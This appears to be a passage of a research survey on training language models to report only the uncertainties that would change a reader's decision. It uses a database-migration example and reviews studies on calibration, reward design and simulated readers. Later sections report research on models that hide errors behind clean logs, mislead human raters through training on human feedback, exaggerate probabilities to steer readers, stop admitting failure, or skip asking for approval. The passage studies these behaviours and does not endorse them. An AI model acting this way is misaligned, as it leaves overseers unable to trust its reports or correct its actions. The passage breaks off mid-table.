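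People captured little of that advantage, and only when the display showed them where the extra information was. Across all conditions, the model with the extra information reduced their error by 6.24 points and the other by 5.96. For people who saw an explanation highlighting the features through which the AI added to human guesses, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. For those who saw an ordinary explanation or none, the averages imply that the model with the extra information did slightly worse than the other.

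The researchers also analysed existing data from more than 5,000 people who tried to identify deepfake videos. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in that task, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

Both measures require a record of decisions and their outcomes, which is easy to collect for house prices and harder for rare faults. If one migration in a hundred is irreversible, a team would need to follow several thousand migrations to see even a few dozen such faults. The team would also have to collect some decisions made without the model's warnings, because once engineers routinely read the warnings, their decisions no longer show what they would have known on their own.

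## Can a model be trained to report only the uncertainty that would change a decision?

In the last example, flags for doubtful backups saved the engineer four hours per hundred migrations because they revealed risks the engineer would otherwise have missed. A person could design a report that includes only such flags. To train a model to make that choice, a developer needs a reward that rises when a report includes useful doubts and falls when it includes useless ones.

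### A reward based on the reader's decision

The natural approach is to score a report by what its reader does next:

R(r) = −L(a(r), θ) − k × t(r)

Here *r* is the report, *a(r)* is the action the reader takes after reading it, θ is the true state of affairs, and L is the loss from the engineer's table. The reader spends *t(r)* hours on the statements of doubt, at a price of *k* per hour. The formula resembles the value of information, but it uses the action the reader actually takes instead of the best one.

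Suppose *k* is 1, each sentence of doubt takes 36 seconds (0.01 hours) to read, and the engineer approves unless the report mentions a risk above 5%. If the true risk is 10%, the average rewards are:

| Doubts in the report | Engineer's action | Loss in hours | Reading time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approve | 2 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Cause of the slow query | Approve | 2 | 0.01 | −2.01 |
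| Rollback | Check | 1 | 0.01 | −1.01 |
| Both | Check | 1 | 0.02 | −1.02 |

With the loss term alone, training would favour the rollback sentence but would be neutral about the slow query, so the model could add that caveat to every report without penalty. Penalising reading time as well gives the model a reason to leave the caveat out. It also gives the model a reason to omit the rollback sentence when the risk is 4%, since the engineer would approve with or without it. But if *k* were above 100, the model would do better to omit the rollback sentence even when the risk is 10%.

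A useless caveat can also distract the engineer from the rollback warning. The loss term includes that harm only if the reader used in training is distracted as easily as a person. It is therefore more important that this reader respond as a person would than that the penalty for taking up attention be exact.

Individual outcomes are also a noisy measure of which report is better. At a 10% risk, a report that omits the rollback sentence scores 0 nine times in ten and −20 once, while a report that includes it always scores −1.01. Omitting the sentence is worse on average but scores higher nine times in ten, so the averages reliably show the difference only after more than a hundred similar cases.

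### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, considered rewarding the outcomes of readers' decisions but judged this too difficult, because a developer would have to trace what readers learned from a text through to their later decisions. They rewarded readers' forecasts instead. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

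They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. In the first, Llama wrote eight paragraphs on each topic, and Claude 2 merged them into one paragraph that stated confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write such a paragraph in one attempt. Applied to the ten migration reports, this stage would produce a single report with about 90% confidence in rollback and 60% in the missing index.

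The second stage used reinforcement learning. The researchers took a trivia question *x* with a known answer *y*, and asked the model for a paragraph *z* about the topic. A simulated reader then answered the question from the paragraph, and the reward was

R = log f(x, z)_y

where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the best paragraph is one that leads the reader to the true probabilities. The simulated reader consisted of two smaller models, one that listed the possible answers in the paragraph and one that assigned each a probability. Because those probabilities didn't have to add up to 1, the researchers penalised any total that differed from 1. Otherwise the model could have earned a high reward with text that made the reader confident in several contradictory answers.

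The comparison model had reinforcement learning for factual accuracy but wrote no confidence statements:

| Training | Calibration error, trivia (human readers) | Right answers, trivia (human readers) | Calibration error, biomedical questions (simulated reader) | Calibration error, biographies (automated check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 0.404 | 59.6% | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| First stage only | 0.163 | 57.4% | 0.389 | 0.301 |
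| Both stages | 0.116 | 60.1% | 0.342 | 0.266 |

Most of the improvement came from the model expressing any doubt at all. The accuracy-trained model sounded certain of every answer, so its calibration error was its share of wrong answers. The second stage made a smaller but consistent difference, including on biographies, which were not in the training.

In this experiment, Band and colleagues used human readers more to measure the confidence expressed in the paragraphs than to stand in for overseers. They told the readers to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore anything they already knew about the answer. They chose 15 readers from 117 people through two rounds of tests, then dropped five whose answers later diverged from Claude 2's. The results show that a careful reader could extract fairly accurate confidence statements from the paragraphs, but not that anyone made a better decision.

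This reward also doesn't encourage a model to leave anything out. It doesn't penalize length, and the question could be about anything the paragraph covers. In one biography, of a Formula 1 car designer, the model attached confidence levels to his employers, his awards and whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. But the choice of questions does influence what a model covers. If every training question were one that an engineer needs answered before approving a migration, the model would be rewarded for an accurate statement about rollback but not for one about the index. Adding a length penalty would then give it a reason to drop the index.

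### Naming the missing information

The engineer can't tell from a probability why the model is unsure. *Diagnostic Uncertainty* describes a way to train models to name what they are unsure of, such as how to find the length of one side of a triangle. A model counts as uncertain about something if its answers improve significantly once it is told that thing, and if that is the earliest such gap in its reasoning. The method samples many descriptions of uncertainty, keeps those that meet both conditions, trains the model on them and repeats.

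To test the descriptions, the researchers gave the model the information it had claimed to lack and measured whether its answers improved. The trained descriptions led to 8% higher accuracy and a 20% greater reduction in the entropy of the answers than descriptions obtained by prompting alone. This is good evidence that the trained descriptions identify real gaps rather than fluent but invented reasons for doubt.

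For the migration, a description like "I don't know whether last night's backup finished" would be more useful than "90% confident", because the engineer could look up the answer. But the test measures improvement in the model's answer, not in the reader's action. The doubt about the slow query would also pass, because telling the model whether the statistics were out of date would improve its account. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that can ask a language model for advice. An agent may have one obviously best action in an unfamiliar situation, yet still need a missing fact to choose correctly in a familiar one. To select doubts for the engineer, a developer could keep the diagnostic test but pass a description only if the missing information could change whether the engineer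 should check.

### Matching actions to probabilities

To report only the doubts that would change a decision, a model also has to work out what a probability implies for that decision. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that small models are bad at this but can learn it. They tested six Gemma and Qwen models of up to 12 billion parameters on questions from 20 datasets, such as whether a student with failing grades will drop out. The model first estimated the probability from the evidence alone. It then saw the same evidence with a choice between acting and holding back, and with the loss from each kind of mistake. Those two losses set the probability at which the model should act, just as the engineer's losses set the 5% threshold.

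The researchers measured two errors. *Belief distortion* is the change in the stated probability when only the stakes change. *Decision error* is the share of actions that contradict the probability stated in the same response. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own probabilities. Their probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise once costs appeared, even though costs are not evidence of whether a student will drop out.

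Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the actions that follow from them. Belief distortion fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. When they wrote out their reasoning, the three most capable models made decision errors in fewer than 2% of cases described in familiar ways. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When training left out a class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, models that answered directly still erred in 16% to 43% of cases.

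This training makes models consistent rather than accurate, since it never uses the real outcomes. A model that wrongly puts the rollback risk at 1% would learn to recommend approval. The model also makes the decision itself instead of informing a reader, so the experiment doesn't test what belongs in a report. It does supply a step that a selective report needs, and it shows that a model told about a 20-hour loss may change its estimate of the risk.

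Larger models already have much of this ability. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether models can tell uncertainty that is merely visible from uncertainty that calls for intervention. The decisions come in related groups of six. GPT-6 Astra got 92.57% of individual decisions right, and all six right in 65% of groups. If its errors were independent, it would get all six right in about 63% of groups, so its mistakes appear to be scattered rather than concentrated in a few difficult groups.

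### Rewarding silence

Two experiments come closer to the reward at the start of this section, although neither selects among a model's own uncertainties. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick out findings from a text that would improve on an existing recommendation. For example, a vision model might estimate the risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, and the language model would look for findings in the radiologist's report that the estimate had missed. The first stage of training used the smallest set of findings that improved the decision as much as possible. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

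- If no finding would have improved the decision, the model earns 1 for reporting nothing and 0 for reporting anything.
- If some findings would have helped, it earns the improvement from the ones it chose, divided by the improvement from the best set.
- Findings that aren't in the text earn 0.

The model can therefore get the highest score by reporting nothing, which isn't possible in any of the uncertainty training described above. In one test, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, using a recommendation drawn from one group of raters. They were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9% of the time when they also saw the selected findings.

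This reward would need to change to suit the engineer. The software checks in hindsight whether a finding would have helped. Suppose the text mentions a doubtful backup, which implies a 10% risk that the migration can't be reversed. In nine cases out of ten the migration turns out to be reversible, so the warning would have wasted an hour and silence earns 1. In the tenth, the warning would have saved 19 hours, but it also earns only 1 because the reward is divided by the best possible improvement. Silence then averages 0.9 and the warning 0.1, even though warning saves an hour on average. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by counting all mistakes equally. For unequal losses, the reward could be the number of hours saved. The warning would then earn −1 nine times and +19 once, an average of +1, while silence would earn 0.

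The other experiment put a price on length and based the reward on real people's decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked volunteers whether short texts were written by a person or by AI. A model supplied hints in the form "Look for...", without giving its own verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people and trained a simulator to predict how people would respond to a given text and hint. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of

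log(predicted chance of a correct human decision) − 0.001 × (number of tokens)

plus a term that kept the model close to its original version. At this price, 60 extra tokens are worthwhile if they raise the chance of a correct decision from 60% to about 64%.

In a new experiment with 1,277 people, those who saw the trained hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for those who saw no hints. Hints trained on people's preferences did little better than no hints. People got only about 54% of the texts right with them, although people had preferred them to untrained hints 62.2% of the time. In the preference data, people tended to choose the longer hint when the two differed by more than 50 words, so training on preferences could encourage the clutter that a selective report is supposed to avoid.

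Between them, these projects have tested most of the parts of the selection reward:

| Work | What the model produces | What training favours | Incentive to leave things out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Text with confidence statements | Accurate forecasts by a simulated reader | None |
| *Diagnostic Uncertainty* | A description of what the model doesn't know | Better answers once the gap is filled | Only the earliest gap counts |
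| Yamin and colleagues | A probability and an action | Actions that follow from the model's probabilities | No action if a cost is missing |
| Guo and colleagues | Findings from a text | Better decisions than the existing recommendation allows | Full reward for silence when nothing helps |
| Shu and colleagues | Hints about a text | Correct decisions by people, as predicted by a simulator | A small price per token |

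None of these studies trained a model to choose which of its own uncertainties to report based on how they would affect a person's action. The evidence that people decide better comes from showing them selected findings and hints, while the evidence about stated uncertainty comes from forecasts and models' own answers. The two methods could plausibly work together, but nobody has tested this.

### When the best report is a bare recommendation

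The selection reward has a flaw that better training wouldn't fix. If the model has the engineer's loss table, and the engineer knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't, no report can lead to a smaller average loss than the best action does. When the best action is to check first, the two-word report "Check first" achieves that loss if the engineer obeys it, and it takes almost no time to read. Any sentence about the risk only adds to the reading time, so the reward is highest for a report that leaves out uncertainty.

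The experiment by Shu and colleagues shows how strong this pressure could be. A version of their model trained to classify the texts itself was right 85.6% of the time, far more often than people with the best hints. If the researchers had allowed the model to give verdicts, a reward for correct decisions would have favoured a verdict that people followed. They excluded verdicts because people tend to adopt an AI's stated belief without thinking for themselves.

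The choice of hints may still have conveyed some of the verdict to people. In one text written by AI, the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" could illustrate either a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests AI, or informal emotional language, which suggests a person. After training, 81.4% of the hints for AI-written texts pointed towards AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. This helped people because the model was usually right, but it means a rule against stating conclusions doesn't ensure that readers get neutral evidence.

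A bare recommendation fails when the overseer knows something that the model doesn't. Suppose one engineer has a separate backup that the model hasn't seen, so an irreversible migration would waste only 5 hours instead of 20. A one-hour check is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%. At a 10% risk, the two engineers should act differently:

| | No separate backup | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|
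| Hours lost if the migration is irreversible | 20 | 5 |
| Action threshold | 5% | 20% |
| Average loss from approving | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Average loss from obeying "Check first" | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Average loss after reading "10% risk" | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |

The recommendation is right for the first engineer but wastes half an hour of the second engineer's time. The probability lets both engineers choose correctly. When the number takes 0.01 hours to read, it is worth including if more than 2% of engineers have a separate backup.

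Sometimes the engineer also needs the reason. Suppose the model reports a 10% risk, nine-tenths of which comes from a missing backup log, and the engineer knows that the backup finished. The remaining risk is only about 1%, so the engineer should approve, which saves almost 0.8 hours compared with checking. But the engineer can't tell from "10% risk" alone whether the model has already taken the backup into account. A short reason, such as "because I can't see the backup log", lets the engineer combine the model's estimate with what they know.

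Training could therefore include readers with different losses and different private knowledge, so that a bare recommendation would score lower than a probability with a reason. It could also withhold some of the losses from the model. In further tests, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both losses with irrelevant text of the same length. The right response was to give the probability, identify what was missing and make no decision. Before training, models that answered directly recognised which losses were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

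A report could also make its advice conditional on the unknown loss. At a 10% risk, a one-hour check is worthwhile if a failure would waste more than 10 hours. The advice "Check first unless a failure would waste less than 10 hours" gives both engineers the right answer without any arithmetic. It assumes that they can estimate their own losses, and it wouldn't help an engineer who knows something about the probability.

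The case for recommendations is weakened further because people don't always follow them. In the toxicity study by Guo and colleagues, people who saw direct predictions from another trained model were right 48.2% of the time, no better than people who didn't see them. The predictions contained the most useful information of any display in the study, so the problem was how people used them. A reward based on real behaviour would account for this, but it requires a reader who responds as real people do.

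### Simulated readers

Training can require hundreds of thousands of reactions to draft reports, far more than a team of engineers could provide. Developers therefore use simulated readers, and a language model asked to play the part is often a poor substitute. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, measured this with 30 undergraduates who answered questions about scientific findings before and after reading about them. The researchers built a simulated student in stages and compared its answers with the students':

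| Version of the simulated reader | Average error in the share of right answers | Correlation with people's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 61 points | −0.06 |
| Also adopts one of several student personas | 60 points | −0.04 |
| Also answers from a short memory of the text | 53 points | 0.07 |
| Also has an "I do not know" option | 40 points | 0.27 |
| Also gives probabilities instead of one answer | 33 points | 0.26 |

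The simplest version got far more questions right than the students did and never answered "I do not know". Telling it to act like a student barely helped. The full version closely matched the students' overall mix of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers, but it was poor at predicting which texts people would learn most from. Soós and colleagues therefore used it to choose training examples and relied on people for the final test.

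An unrealistically good reader would undermine a reward for selective reports. It would find the rollback warning among 32 probabilities as easily as if the warning stood alone, so the other probabilities would seem to do no harm beyond adding length. It might also work out the risk from the rest of the report and check without the warning, which would make the warning look useless. Shu and colleagues found a similar problem when a language model played the reader. With the same untrained hints, the model was right 76.4% of the time and people only 51.3%, probably because the model could recognise AI-written text without help. People were then right 55.2% of the time with hints trained on the model's decisions, compared with 63.8% with hints trained on people's decisions.

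Even a simulator built from real decisions can mispredict how well people will do. This one predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with the hints trained to score well on it, but they were right 63.7% of the time before statistical adjustment. For hints from the three other training methods tested, its predictions were equal to the real results or too low. This suggests that training had produced hints that worked better on the simulator than on people. Developers could reduce the gap by collecting new decisions from people using the trained hints and updating the simulator, though each round requires more volunteers.

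Soós and colleagues warn that optimising articles for measured learning could sacrifice nuance and uncertainty, because the questions they use to measure it have definite answers. A model rewarded for helping a simulated engineer answer "Can the team roll back?" with yes or no would have a similar incentive to hide the remaining doubt. The model gains from stating a probability only if the simulated reader can respond to it.

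### Probabilities that steer the reader

The selection reward depends on what the engineer does, not on whether the stated probability is true. When the true risk is 10%, reports of 6%, 10% and 90% all lead an attentive engineer to check, so they earn the same reward. With a less attentive engineer, exaggerating can earn a higher reward. If this engineer checks only when the stated risk is at least 60%, reporting 60% saves an hour on average compared with reporting the true 10%.

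The exaggeration harms anyone else who relies on the number. The colleague whose check takes ten hours has a threshold of 50%. At the true risk, approving without a check loses this colleague 2 hours on average, but a stated risk of 60% leads to a 10-hour check. If the engineer later notices that only one in ten of these warnings is justified, even a stated 60% may no longer prompt a check, and the model would gain by exaggerating more.

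A developer could add a Brier penalty for inaccurate probabilities, with weight *m*. Stating 60% instead of 10% increases the average penalty by *m* × 0.5², or 0.25*m*, so the model earns more by being honest if *m* is above 4. But if a failure would waste 200 hours, getting the engineer to check saves 19 hours on average, and *m* would have to be above 76. No fixed weight removes the incentive to exaggerate when the stakes can be arbitrarily high.

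Separating the two tasks seems safer. One model, trained only for accuracy, would estimate the probabilities without seeing the losses. Another would choose which estimates to include but couldn't change them. Where the losses are known, ordinary software might choose instead. Wang and colleagues used software this way to apply the abstention threshold to models' stated confidence, rather than having the models apply it. Separating the tasks also prevents the belief distortion that Yamin and colleagues measured.

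### One report, several decisions

A model trained on a single decision can also omit what another reader needs. The engineer can ignore the cause of the slow query, but reporting the six-to-four split saves the colleague who fixes it 1.7 hours on average. The reward can cover several readers by adding up their losses:

R(r) = −Σⱼ wⱼ L(aⱼ(r), θ; j) − k × t(r)

Here *j* runs over the readers, wⱼ is how often reader *j* uses a report, and L(aⱼ(r), θ; j) is that reader's loss. If the extra sentence did no harm beyond taking 0.01 hours of the engineer's time, it would be worth including even if the colleague used just 1% of the reports. If it also made the engineer 30% less likely to heed the rollback warning, the total harm would be 0.31 hours, and the sentence would be worth including only if the colleague used more than about 18% of the reports.

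Developers rarely know these weights in advance, and a report may reach readers nobody anticipated. The forecasting reward from Band and colleagues is more robust here because an accurate forecast is useful for many decisions, but it doesn't select the uncertainties that matter to a particular reader. When the readers are known, the model could write separate reports, one for the engineer about rollback and one for the colleague about the query. The colleague's caveat would then no longer distract the engineer.

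## What can go wrong when the model chooses what to leave out?

With separate reports, the engineer wouldn't have to read caveats meant for the colleague, but neither reader would know what the model had left out. They also couldn't tell whether the model had omitted a doubt to be helpful or because training happened to reward leaving doubts out.

### Why a well-meaning adviser might withhold something

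Extra information can't hurt a reader who weighs it correctly and absorbs it without effort. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) studied what changes when absorbing it takes effort. In their model, the adviser wants only good decisions, while the reader also wants to save effort. They proved that the adviser should always disclose everything if there is a single issue with two possible answers, such as whether the team can roll back. With three or more possibilities, the adviser can sometimes do better by withholding something.

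Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, worked out what to withhold in an example about a teacher and an exam. The answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of its distance from the right answer. The teacher decides in advance how much the lessons will reveal, and the student then decides how much of that to take in. Learning takes effort, equal to

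κ × (squared distance between the student's probabilities before and after)

where κ measures how hard it is to concentrate. The student bothers to tell two labels apart only if

(difference between the resulting answers)² ≥ κ × (squared distance between the resulting beliefs)

The squared distance between any two certain beliefs is 2. Telling "true" from "false" changes the answer by 2, so it is worth the effort until κ reaches 2, but telling "true" from "uncertain" changes it by only 1, so it stops being worth the effort when κ passes 0.5.

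Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 0.6. If the lessons reveal everything, the student doesn't learn which questions are uncertain and in effect sorts them at random among the true and false ones. The student answers every question with 2/3 or −2/3, and the average squared error is 0.22. If the teacher instead presents about 7% of the true and false answers as uncertain, the label "uncertain" changes the student's beliefs less, so it takes less effort to absorb, and the student is just willing to learn all three labels. The student gets only the mislabelled questions wrong, and the average error falls to 0.04. When concentrating is harder still, the teacher does best by presenting uncertain answers as true or false. If there are only two possible answers, withholding can't improve the exam result, because the student has no second distinction to neglect.

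This is a weaker argument for selective reports than it first seems. In the theory, the student can ignore irrelevant material without effort, so the theory gives no reason to leave out the cause of the slow query. The reason to leave it out comes from the evidence about alert fatigue. The theory instead supports withholding true and useful information, which is harder to accept.

The teacher's gain also depends on not counting the student's effort, which rises from 0.13 to 0.35 in the example. For the student, the increase outweighs the better exam result. A teacher who weighed effort as the student does should always disclose everything, because the student would ignore exactly what the teacher wanted ignored.

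Finally, the teacher has to know κ and keep to a policy that the student understands. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) studied a related problem and found that being bound to a policy is valuable even if the adviser and reader want the same thing, because the adviser will otherwise exaggerate. A language model isn't bound to a policy unless its developer finds a way to bind it.

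### Hiding things from someone with the same goals

An assistant may also have reasons unrelated to effort for restricting what a person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that receives the same payoff as the human it helps. Only the human knows the preferences behind the payoff, and each may observe things the other can't. The assistant interferes if it takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise identical effects would have. Emmons and colleagues identified three incentives to interfere.

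An assistant may know something that it can't say directly. In one example, a person asks a computer to list the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system but has no way to send a message, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list, and the person picks a version that works.

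An assistant may also mislead a person in order to learn what they prefer. Suppose someone has to choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it were built around graphics chips, observes which one the person picks, and uses the answer in later decisions. The person benefits from those later decisions but has chosen this computer based on false information.

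People's mistakes also give the model an incentive to leave things out. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader expects a benefit of 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when the difference is larger. At one level of reliability, the summary's readers choose correctly 98% of the time and gain 3.93 on average. The manual's readers almost never choose wrongly when the difference is 7, but they choose correctly only 73% of the time when it is 1, so they gain 3.86 on average. The summary is better by less than 2%, and only if people err in this way. It also hides how much is at stake, which an engineer needs to know to set a threshold.

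In a simulation with five products, the more private knowledge the assistant had, the more products it did best to hide. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which effectively made the choice for them.

Emmons and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result. There is always some best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the human can learn, even if a single act of hiding, viewed alone, would. For example, removing versions from the CUDA list takes information away from someone who doesn't know why they are missing, but it informs someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible ones, because every version left on the list must work.

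If an engineer knows that the model mentions every rollback risk above 5%, the engineer can infer from a report with no warning that the model puts the risk at 5% or less. If the engineer doesn't know the rule, the same report could mean that the risk is low, that the model didn't consider it, or that the model treats a 30% risk as too small to mention.

The theorem guarantees only that such a pair of strategies exists, not that people would use it. In the example with the two computers, the person would have to use the choice as a code, picking the first machine to show that they like graphics chips, though neither machine has one. Such codes are unnecessary if the person and the AI can exchange unlimited messages without penalty and the person responds optimally. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real messages take time and that people and AI systems may misunderstand each other.

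### An assistant that stops asking

Giving overseers better information of their own, though a natural safeguard, can lead an assistant to consult them less, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their game, the assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or refuse. Earlier work had shown that an assistant with the human's goals can always wait if the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues considered cases where the human and the assistant each know something the other doesn't.

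In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is type A or type B, and the person knows which of three versions of the operating system is running. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Value of running type A | Value of running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
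| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. The pair does best if the assistant asks every time and the person approves only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the person can see the full number, the pair does best if the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The person can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so they refuse on version 1.0 and approve on the other two. The average rises to 4/3, but the assistant asks half as often. On version 1.1, it runs type A code that loses 2 without giving the person a chance to refuse.

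The table also shows the effect of requiring the assistant to always ask. A person who sees the full version number but not the code type would then approve on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6, which is 1/6 lower than without the rule. If the assistant also named the code type when it asked, the person could choose correctly in all six cases and the average would rise to 5/3. Adding one fact to the request therefore raises the average more here than letting the assistant skip requests.

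Garber and colleagues proved that letting the assistant send a few more kinds of message can also make it ask less often. A best strategy in which it always asks is guaranteed to exist only if it can report everything it has observed. Their proofs assume shared goals, a rational human, a single round, and approval that takes no time. The payoff never falls in these examples, so they matter mainly to people who see a benefit in being asked that the payoff leaves out, such as being able to stop a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

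### When training rewards a clean report

So far the assistant has shared the human's goal, but training doesn't ensure this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens if those people see only part of what the model did. The paper assumes that people tend to prefer whichever output seems better given what they can see. Under that assumption, training maximises how good the results look rather than how good they are.

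Suppose an engineer rates reports immediately after reading them, and a migration has a 10% risk of being irreversible, in which case approving it would lose 20 hours. If the report mentions the risk, the engineer checks and expects to lose 1 hour. If it doesn't, the engineer assumes the usual 1% risk and approves, expecting to lose 0.2 hours when the true expected loss is 2. The engineer therefore rates the report without the warning higher, because it appears to save 0.8 hours, and training on such ratings would teach the model to leave the warning out.

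A model can gain approval by increasing how much people overestimate its results, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In their example, an agent installs software and discards the error messages, so anyone reading the log doesn't know that the installation failed. This works only on people who aren't suspicious enough of a clean log. If people are too suspicious, the agent spends effort proving that it did the work, for instance by printing long logs that nobody wants to read. The researchers call this overjustification. They proved that a policy learned from partial observations must show at least one of these faults if it isn't truly the best policy and the best policy wouldn't have won the most approval.

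The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what people observe. The gap between apparent and real results would disappear if people knew the model's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, though Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. A report without a warning would no longer look good to an engineer who knew that the model hid risks of 10%.

It is less clear whether ordinary training has this effect in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long stories and their solutions to programming problems. They reported that training on human feedback made the models better at convincing people their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

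In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and blamed much of the effect on faults in the set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model, which scores answers during training in place of a person, did not receive the stories. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate.

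They reran only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. They still accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead. Their result also fits Lang and colleagues' theory, because the original reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. Training improved the answers once both the model and its judge could see the evidence.

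A model can also stop admitting failure when its reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model on puzzles in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model initially tended to report its failures, and the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. Across 20 repetitions of the same training, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In one test, ten runs that continued from the same halfway point with different random draws ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%.

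Feng and colleagues attribute this to how loosely the training determined when to report a failure. They tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." With no rule about when to use it, the phrase appeared in between 0% and 90% of answers, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers also made admissions much more consistent, although the small model then solved fewer puzzles. For the migration reports, these results favour training on an explicit rule about which doubts to mention over hoping that a general habit of candour survives. A team also can't assume that a retrained model reports doubts as its predecessor did, even if both score the same on the task.

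### Who decides what is relevant?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an adviser can leave value judgements to the person being advised. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The engineer's threshold depends on the same thing.

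Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that settling on a probability of, say, 10% is itself a decision to accept the claim that the probability is 10%.

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion by improving both his arguments. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must report results, and she draws on the difference between private and public decisions. A language model that may write only "unlikely" or "possible" also has to choose one of them for a 6% risk, and its choice should depend on which misunderstanding would do more harm.

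Jeffrey's proposal works well for a doubt that is already in the report, but it doesn't help a model decide which of 32 probabilities to include. Leaving out a probability treats it as too small to matter, which is the kind of judgement Rudner described. But the engineer can make that judgement for the model by supplying the losses it should apply.

Some doubts have no agreed probability or loss. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, describe a physician whose patient visits often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. Software could estimate the chance of each illness, but the physician also has to decide whether to ask about abuse directly, and what to write in a record that could put the patient at risk. Reasonable physicians with the same facts may disagree about these decisions. A percentage would misrepresent such a doubt,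 and Delacroix and colleagues suggest that software could instead prompt the physician to allow more time for the patient's story. Similarly, software that gives feedback on a student's essay could mark which comments concern technical faults and which depend on a contested interpretation.

They argue that professions should decide together how AI systems express such doubts. In medicine, this could mean that physicians, ethicists and patient advocates agree on when the software should raise a concern and in what words, then revise the rules with experience. The proposal is untested and would take far more work than setting a threshold, but they identify a real gap in selection by expected loss. A model that ranks doubts by hours lost would never mention that a migration deletes customers' old complaints and that some people might object, because nobody has quantified the objection.

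### A hundred omissions that were each correct

A threshold can fail when it applies to one decision at a time, even if the model is honest and its probabilities are accurate. Suppose a team plans a hundred migrations, each with an independent 1% risk of being irreversible. The risk is below the engineer's 5% threshold every time, so the model never mentions it. Each omission is correct, since a one-hour check would save only 0.2 hours on average. Yet across all hundred migrations, the team loses 20 hours on average.

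Suppose the team could spend five hours on a snapshot, a complete copy of the database that would make all hundred migrations reversible. The snapshot is worth the time only when there are more than 25 migrations, so nobody would take one for a single migration.

| Migrations covered | Expected loss without the snapshot | Chance that at least one is irreversible | Average gain from the snapshot |
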